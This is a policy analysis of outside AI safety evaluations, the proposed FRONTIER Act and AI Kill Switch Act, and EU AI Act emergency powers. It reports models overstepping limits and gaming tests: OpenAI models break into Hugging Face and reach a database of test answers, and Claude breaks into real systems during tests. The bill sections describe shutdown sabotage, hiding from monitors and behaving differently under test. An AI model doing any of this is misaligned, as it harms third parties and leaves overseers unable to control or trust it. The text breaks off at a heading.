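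Good safeguards might carry over to the next model, but limited capabilities are reassuring only until they improve. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of Anthropic's evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

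It is unclear how an act-first rule should treat a finding like this. METR's review would not trigger a rule that applied only when an evaluator thought a model was dangerous, but it probably would trigger one that applied whenever a developer had failed to show that its model was safe. METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about AI that automates research, agreeing that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but calling the evidence "inadequate to establish this". The stricter rule could therefore have restricted Anthropic's models twice in one year, although METR thought the risk was low both times.

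Anthropic did not have to act on the October review, but its reviewers can still influence what it publishes. When METR (2026) examined a February report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, Anthropic supplied a revised version in March, and METR expected the company to update the public version to match. The revision was a useful result, but it did not change the model.

The next disagreement was over a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its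 threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

In reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR, and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. So METR could say that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold in its policy, but Anthropic would decide whether it had. Anthropic also sets that threshold, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

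### Who gets to hear a finding

Because these findings bind nobody, the right to publish them matters a great deal. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a later Reuters story, describes how the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. To address this problem, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

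Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted. The October review came out five days later but under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

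Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at that level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could therefore keep an alarming finding from the public, although it says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review. OpenAI also kept tight control over a summer pilot. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could publish only a broad summary, could not disclose redactions, and had not verified the fixes that OpenAI reported.

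Redactions can make a published finding hard to check. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's November work on the speed of Anthropic's research, including analysis of what might slow it down. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, since METR itself was worried that AI research is speeding up. But METR said the removed material included some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk, so readers cannot judge whether its worry is justified.

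Apollo's terms with OpenAI handle redactions more carefully than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

The rule on what employees say is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week during training. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but it also gives the company some control over publication of the testimony most likely to embarrass it. Staff may be less willing to talk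 if they expect OpenAI to learn what they said.

Companies can influence evaluators less openly through money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, including holding no equity in the company it assesses. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged to readers of its reports that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, NPR found.

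### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

An earlier proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), would have given evaluations much more force. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would automatically pause training and deployment. Other developers would be told the result and would pause work on similar models, restrict access to any they had already released, and hold back related research. During the pause, investigators would work out what had gone wrong. Work would resume only once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

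This is an act-first rule, because developers stop before anyone has fully analysed the finding. Alaga and Schuett described several ways to enforce it. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure or agree among themselves to pause. A single auditor could test models from several companies, each of which had promised to pause if any model failed. Or a law could require the tests and the pauses. The shared-auditor version is the most interesting comparison with 2026, because contracts would have made a private evaluator's finding binding on both the company whose model failed and its competitors.

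In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 93% agreed that AI labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The proposal left open the hardest question, which is how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid missing dangerous models. They did not define which models were similar enough to pause together. They warned that competitors who agree to withhold products might break antitrust law, though a shared auditor could ease that problem.

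Company policies have since moved away from automatic pauses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its plan for managing risks as its models improve. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risks. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* records this criticism and Amodei's reply that the change is necessary for flexibility. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Senior executives and the board can still block a major advance, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

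OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to the tests under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy for managing severe risks. An outside evaluator's result is therefore one more piece of evidence for OpenAI to consider.

Companies sometimes hold models back without an outside order. Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that the delay reduced its lead over competitors. That summer he also argued that the government should have the power to block releases. That is consistent with dropping a unilateral promise, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, while a legal requirement could apply to all of them.

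### Should the findings stay advisory?

Many people who design and run evaluations doubt that the tests are good enough to be legally binding. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, called tests that cover whole systems or several AI agents at once "a mess." Ryan reports that Anthropic has made the same point about its own work, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

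Some of this weakness comes from how little time companies allow. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent assessment often needs at least 20. Companies' argument that findings are too unreliable to bind them is somewhat weaker when they also decide how long evaluators get. Longer access would remove this avoidable problem, but not deeper ones, such as models behaving differently when they recognise a test.

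The other main argument is that companies will cooperate more if cooperating cannot get them shut down. McCandlish argues that "the more access reviewers have, the clearer a picture they can form". A developer that feared an immediate ban might share less and record less. There is some evidence that voluntary sharing brings problems to light. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth in August because they were gathering material to share with METR. It was in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

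That is a real benefit, and Anthropic might have been slower to hand over the transcripts if METR could have used them to order a shutdown. But advisory status has not made companies fully open. The disputes over publication arose even though evaluators had no power to stop a model, and the companies' main stated fear was losing trade secrets. A legal duty to provide access could also encourage candour, at least if the penalties for hiding evidence were worse than the consequences of revealing it.

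In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also writes that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility" and presents evaluators as a way for outsiders to verify that it is meeting that responsibility. Anthropic knows its models best, and an evaluator with a veto would make decisions without bearing most of the consequences.

Critics object that this lets the developer judge its own case. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison works for access, but bank supervisors are backed by a regulator with legal powers. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, so the criticism is now weaker on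 publication, but it still applies to what happens after METR publishes.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl worries more about who pays the evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could take its business to "a more compliant competitor". Scholl expects the same from private verifiers of AI, even licensed ones like the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act. The analogy fits Accenture better than METR, which takes no fees. Making findings binding would not fix this problem and could make it worse, because a company would have more reason to hire a lenient evaluator if a strict one could take its model off the market.

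## Two US bills for emergency orders: the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026 would let federal officials restrict an AI model immediately and hear the developer's objections afterwards. Neither has become law. The FRONTIER Act would connect this power to the work of outside evaluators, whose findings are not currently binding. The AI Kill Switch Act would limit the power to cases where a model has already done something dangerous.

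### The Hugging Face incident and the bills' progress

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities when they chained together weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's live systems and reached a database that held solutions to the test.

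Observers disagree about how much the incident proved. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, warned after the disclosure that powerful AI systems can "go rogue". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system had done what its operators directed it to do. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), partly supports Thierer, since it describes a test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". But Nairametrics reports that the models went beyond the test's intended scope, and they ended up inside another company's database.

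Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI's announcement. This is evidence against the concern, reported by Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The sponsors also cited the June export controls on Anthropic's models when they introduced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* (2026).

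The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill was still changing in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had published an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would leave stronger state laws in force. The July text is therefore the only complete one.

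Lieu's bill is with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then must start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in such bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. He could therefore veto a bill that Congress passes.

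### How an evaluator's finding would reach the Secretary

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess its safety work continuously. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

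A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give someone help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. An IVO would need judgment as well as technical skill to apply this definition. It would have to weigh, for example, a model's value to medical research against the chance of a mass-casualty attack, so two IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions.

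Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a model's filters fail to block help with biological weapons. It must send the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the wording first. The developer has 14 days, until 15 March, to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the department the opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

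The model can stay available throughout. Even if the IVO considers the developer's plan inadequate, the developer does not have to change the plan or withdraw the model. The developer can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its reports, but the bill sets no penalty for continuing to offer a model that the IVO thinks is unsafe. The department must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the licensing rules for IVOs and may refer to the IVOs' own failings.

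If the IVO decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue an emergency order but has no deadline for deciding and no duty to explain a refusal. The bill offers little between a report that the developer must answer and an order that can shut the model down, and Fathom wants the sponsors to fill that gap.

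IVOs would have good reason to report weaknesses. The department would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to make the recommended fix. A false alarm carries no comparable penalty. This incentive should offset some of the pressure on IVOs to please the developers that hire them, though it may also lead them to warn about minor weaknesses. Those warnings do less damage if the IVO cannot itself stop a model.

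### How imminent the risk must be

The word "imminent" suggests a high bar, but the bill defines it as "present or impending", which may lower the bar because a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model with badly broken safeguards poses a present risk, even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" pointless, and that Congress must have meant a catastrophe that is about to happen. Whether an ordinary adverse finding could justify an order depends largely on which reading a court accepts.

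The definition would also limit the kind of defence that Anthropic offered in June, when it showed that other models could do everything in Amazon's report. The bill excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer could not rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival chatbot has the same flaw. That argument might work better under the part of the definition on weapons, which covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", because anyone can use a rival's public chatbot.

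The exclusion would also affect orders based on findings like GAO's. The chatbots' attack plans contained no new information, so such an order would probably have to rely on how quickly the chatbots assembled the plans.

### What a provisional order would do

To use the emergency power in Section 8 of the bill, the Secretary would normally need a written finding, with its factual basis, that a developer's work on a model or use of it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" of the risk. The power extends to models that a company is still developing or using only internally, so it could reach a model like the unreleased one that broke into Hugging Face.

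Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip the notice, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so a future Secretary could argue that 90 minutes is enough, which is how long officials gave Anthropic in June.

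The Secretary must also support a final order with a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published testing methods relevant to the finding. Provisional orders do not require an assessment. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none would never have to provide an assessment. This is a weakness in the bill, because agreed methods would greatly narrow disputes about evidence.

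An order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it, although it must include a timeline for compliance. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on the original model's outputs.

The Secretary can restrict particular users or uses, or make the restriction depend on whether a certain safeguard is in place. For a flaw like the one Amazon reported, the Secretary could require the developer to block requests for exploit code until it had installed a better classifier, and leave the rest of the service running. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, describe how.

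Disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could also face up to 10 years in prison. The Attorney General could also get a court injunction without showing that the breach would cause irreparable harm, which courts often require.

### The hearing and the burden of proof

The developer has 10 days after being served with the order to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary must also give the developer all the information the order is based on. This would improve on what happened in June, when Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

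The Secretary's burden of proof at the hearing may be light, because the Secretary need only show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define "adequate evidence", though the phrase has been used before in US nuclear regulation.

Adequate evidence presumably means less than proof that the danger is more likely than not, since the Secretary may have acted on a preliminary view. Suppose an IVO gets dangerous weapons advice from a model in three of 20 attempts, and the developer cannot reproduce the result. The Secretary might well have adequate evidence for an order, even if the two sides still disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate. A ruling for the Secretary would not necessarily settle that disagreement.

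The Secretary would also be judging their own order. A hearing officer could conduct the hearing, but the Secretary would choose the officer. Anthropic would have faced a similar problem if it had appealed in June.

A developer willing to fix the problem has the quicker option of asking the Secretary to lift the order. It can apply at any time, and the Secretary must answer in writing within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer has met the order's stated conditions, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order.

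A developer that installed a new filter and applied on day 5 would therefore have an answer by day 19. If it asked for a hearing on day 5, it might wait until day 35. Many developers would probably choose the filter even if they thought the finding was wrong, because the model would return to service sooner. But then nobody would have to decide whether the model had been dangerous without the filter.

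### A worked timeline

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order, and the developer uses its full 10 days before applying for a hearing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the order, and it takes effect. |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing. |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline for ruling arrives. |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it. |

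A provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing ruling, whichever comes first, unless a final order replaces it sooner. In this example, seven days after the ruling would be day 47, so the 45-day limit applies and the Secretary has five days after the ruling to issue a final order.

A developer can shorten the provisional order by applying sooner. If it applies on day *a* and the Secretary takes *r* days to rule, the order lapses on day *a + r + 7* or day 45, whichever is earlier. If the developer applies on day 1 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the order lapses on day 38. If the Secretary takes the full 30 days, applying on day 8 or later does not shorten the order, because the 45-day limit applies. Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions only the 45-day limit, so a developer that relied on it could wait too long to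 apply.

The deadlines also put pressure on the Secretary, who can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after ruling. A Secretary who had not ruled by day 45 would lose the chance to issue a final order. The Secretary could not start again with a second provisional order against the same activity unless it rested on materially different facts. This requirement is a sensible safeguard against a series of short orders that add up to a long ban.

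A final order lasts up to 90 days. If the Secretary issued one on day 44, it could run until day 134, more than four months after the original service. The Secretary could then renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the developer has no right to another expedited hearing and would have to apply for the order to be lifted or go to court.

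### When a court could review the order

No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary never did, the provisional order could expire on day 45 without any judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Any ruling on the evidence would be the Secretary's own, and there might be none if the developer had not asked for a hearing. Section 8 also provides no compensation for a developer whose model turns out to have been safe.

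A short period without court review is easier to defend if the danger is immediate. A judge who had to decide in the first few days would know little about the model, and a mistaken stay could let the catastrophe happen. That argument weakens over time, because by day 40 the Secretary must have held a hearing if the developer promptly asked for one, and a court could review the record. The bill still makes the developer wait for a final order before seeking court review, and that order may never be issued.

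The exception for constitutional claims is narrow. A developer could use it to ask a court to hold that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, violates the Constitution, but not merely to argue that the Secretary had misread a test result. It is less clear whether a developer could argue that a particular order had denied it a fair process.

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, but the developer must keep complying unless the court suspends the order. The court can cancel or suspend a final order only if it finds the order arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard usually ask whether the agency considered the evidence properly and explained its conclusion, without deciding afresh whether the agency was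 right.

Unusually, the same standard applies to a stay. The judge would have to find that the order was unlawful, rather than weigh the developer's chances of winning against the harm of waiting. A developer might therefore get temporary relief only when the court was nearly ready to decide the whole case, and a 90-day order could have expired by then.

### The exclusivity clause

If the bill passed, section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that bypassed section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. This may be one of the bill's most valuable protections for developers, because the hearing and the deadlines would offer little protection if officials could act under another law that didn't require them.

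But the clause might not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick based that order on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that section 8 does not apply. The developer could reply that the clause covers any action officials take "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, but would need evidence of their real motives.

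The exclusivity clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. Another law could authorise this kind of restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8, and Lieu's bill does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could argue that a shutdown order from the Department of Homeland Security was unenforceable. The department would have to answer that it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk. Congress could avoid that dispute by adding a sentence or two to either bill.

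### How the AI Kill Switch Act differs

Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users or shut the systems down completely. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

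Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage also counts. Some of these incidents involve no physical harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act before a disaster. But a covered incident must already have happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow an order based on risk alone.

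The bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming "or other structured testing", which produces most adverse findings. If an evaluator found that a model sabotaged its own shutdown in nine out of ten tests, the Secretary could not issue an order until the model did it outside a test. Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak would probably not have counted either, even though the sponsors cited the restrictions on Anthropic's models when they introduced the bill.

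Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable, because a company that risked a shutdown whenever a test went badly might test less. But this exclusion is broad enough to protect a company that finds a problem and releases the model anyway, as well as one that fixes the problem.

It isn't clear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a "controlled environment", but the department could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers other structured testing, which the bill does not define. The sponsors could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends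 when a model gets out of the test environment.

Once an order is in force, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must comply in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition is refused without explanation. A company that petitioned at the end of day 2 would therefore know the outcome by day 7. This is much faster than the FRONTIER Act's hearing, but it gives the company much less protection, because the bill does not require the Secretary to hold a hearing on the petition, hand over the evidence or meet any stated standard of proof.

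The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers better access to the courts than the FRONTIER Act does. The company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, and does not limit the court's usual power to grant a stay. A developer could therefore ask a judge for relief within days, while a developer under a FRONTIER provisional order would still be waiting for the Secretary to rule.

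The order also requires the company to preserve the model's weights (the numerical values that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (the data recorded while it was running). Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement. Preserving them could matter a great deal in a later dispute over what the model did, because an independent expert could examine the same model and data.

However, the AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders, does not require them to be renewed, and does not require the Secretary to lift them once the danger has passed. If a company finished fixing its model on day 90, it would be too late to ask for reconsideration or petition the appeals court, and the company would depend on the Secretary's willingness to withdraw the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company could apply on day 90 and would be entitled to a written answer by day 104.

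The bill requires the ordered action to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", so a company could argue that an indefinite shutdown was disproportionate. But it would have to make that argument to a court within 60 days, before anyone knew how long the shutdown would last. An expiry date on the order would protect the company more reliably.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that breached an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. The department would have to offer the company a hearing before fining it. The bill guarantees no other hearing, so a company that obeyed the order might never get one from the department.

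### The arguments over the two bills

Lieu mainly argues that AI companies have no legal obligation to keep a way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems begin to carry out financial transactions and cyber operations. This supports the technical requirement more strongly than the emergency power, because a company with a working off switch can use it without an order and has strong reasons to stop a model that is attacking others. The emergency power matters when a company disputes the danger or would lose too much by acting alone. Asianet Newsable reports that several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

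Thierer doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and the AI Kill Switch Act's own requirements support this criticism. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. A Kill Switch order would therefore be more useful for keeping a model offline after an attack than for interrupting one.

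Thierer also thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve the emergencies it is meant for. Nobody can test that prediction before the law exists, but the missing expiry date makes it more plausible, since officials who had shut down a model by mistake would have no deadline to reconsider. Thierer also worries that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. That worry applies more to the technical rules than to emergency orders, which a company cannot satisfy in advance.

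Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to "provide developers with clear rules of the road". That claim is fair compared with the June order, because a developer would know the Secretary's reasons, the deadlines and the conditions for getting its model back. But the bill is less clear about when the Secretary could act, which depends heavily on the meaning of "imminent". In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step" because it recognises that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight.

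ARI is more critical of this bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. This is slightly overstated, because members of the public, including a developer's own staff, could confidentially report critical safety incidents, but the bill would not protect employees from being fired for doing so. An employee may be the first to know that a developer has misled its IVO, so better protection could help the Secretary act on accurate information.

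The bill also leaves a gap in who would warn the Secretary. Any developer of a frontier model could receive an emergency order, but only the largest would have an IVO with a duty to refer an imminent risk. Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. AP reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a research group, wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Wider audits would help, but annual compliance checks are unlikely to catch a danger that develops within days.

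The Secretary would need expert staff to judge these warnings. The bill's text largely supports the complaint in the title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill has the Secretary appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, but it sets out no staff or structure for the office, and the only money it raises for the office is a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. The office would have to license the IVOs, read their reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. It might have as little as 30 days to help defend an order against a developer that knew the model far better.

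## European law: the AI Act's provisional measures and Italy's ChatGPT order

The European Union's AI Act already lets officials restrict an AI product or model before any court has looked at the evidence, as the two US bills would. The powers over the most general models date from 2 August 2026, and by early December the European Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Italy has a completed case under a different law. Its data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, allowed it back within a month, fined OpenAI in 2024, and lost in court in 2026.

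The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, such as Claude Fable 5. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most systems under a procedure in Articles 79 and 81. The Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to supervise general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

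### How a national authority restricts an AI system

Suppose that in 2028 a Spanish authority suspects a hiring program of unfairly rejecting women. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority must have "sufficient reason" to think the program presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must then evaluate whether the program complies with the Act. It can issue an order under this article only if it finds that the company has broken a rule, so an alarming test result is not enough. Article 82 fills part of the gap by letting authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

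If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to correct the program, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days away, or sooner if other EU product laws require it.

The authority must normally hear the company before making this demand. Article 79 applies a rule from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation that gives a company at least 10 working days to respond to a proposed measure. The authority can skip this step in urgent cases, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. If the company received both periods in full, it would have 25 working days, or about five weeks, between learning of the concern and facing a restriction. In an emergency, the authority could shorten this to a few days.

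If the company has not done enough by the deadline, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or ban the program in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, explaining the alleged breach, the risk, how long the measures will last and what the company argued in reply.

The other authorities and the Commission can then object. If none of them does, the Act treats the restriction as justified. If there is an objection, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company, evaluate the restriction and decide whether it was justified. The time limits are shorter for the practices that the Act bans in Article 5.

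| Step | Banned practice | Any other breach |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | 30 days | Three months |
| The Commission rules on a disputed restriction | 60 days | Six months |

The last two periods both start with the notification, so the Commission's six months include the three months for objections. A restriction on the hiring program could be in force for half a year before the Commission said whether it was justified. Every member state would have to take appropriate measures against the program if the Commission approved the restriction, and Spain would have to withdraw the restriction if the Commission rejected it. Neither article provides compensation for the lost sales.

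The advantage of this review over an ordinary appeal is that the company does not have to sue to get it, but the company cannot trigger it either. If no other authority objects within three months, the restriction counts as "justified", even if nobody outside Spain has examined the evidence. The company keeps its procedural rights and can still go to a Spanish court, where national law determines whether a challenge suspends the restriction.

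The procedure has few rules to enforce so far because EU legislators postponed the main ones for high-risk systems when they amended the Act in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, authorities will mostly enforce the bans in Article 5 and some transparency duties.

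The same amendment added two bans to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they cover systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can fall under these bans if such images are a foreseeable result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A dispute over such a generator could closely resemble one over a jailbreak, since the company might argue that its filters were adequate. The dispute would follow the faster timetable, and the Commission's ruling would be due within 60 days.

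### Chatbots built by the model's own developer

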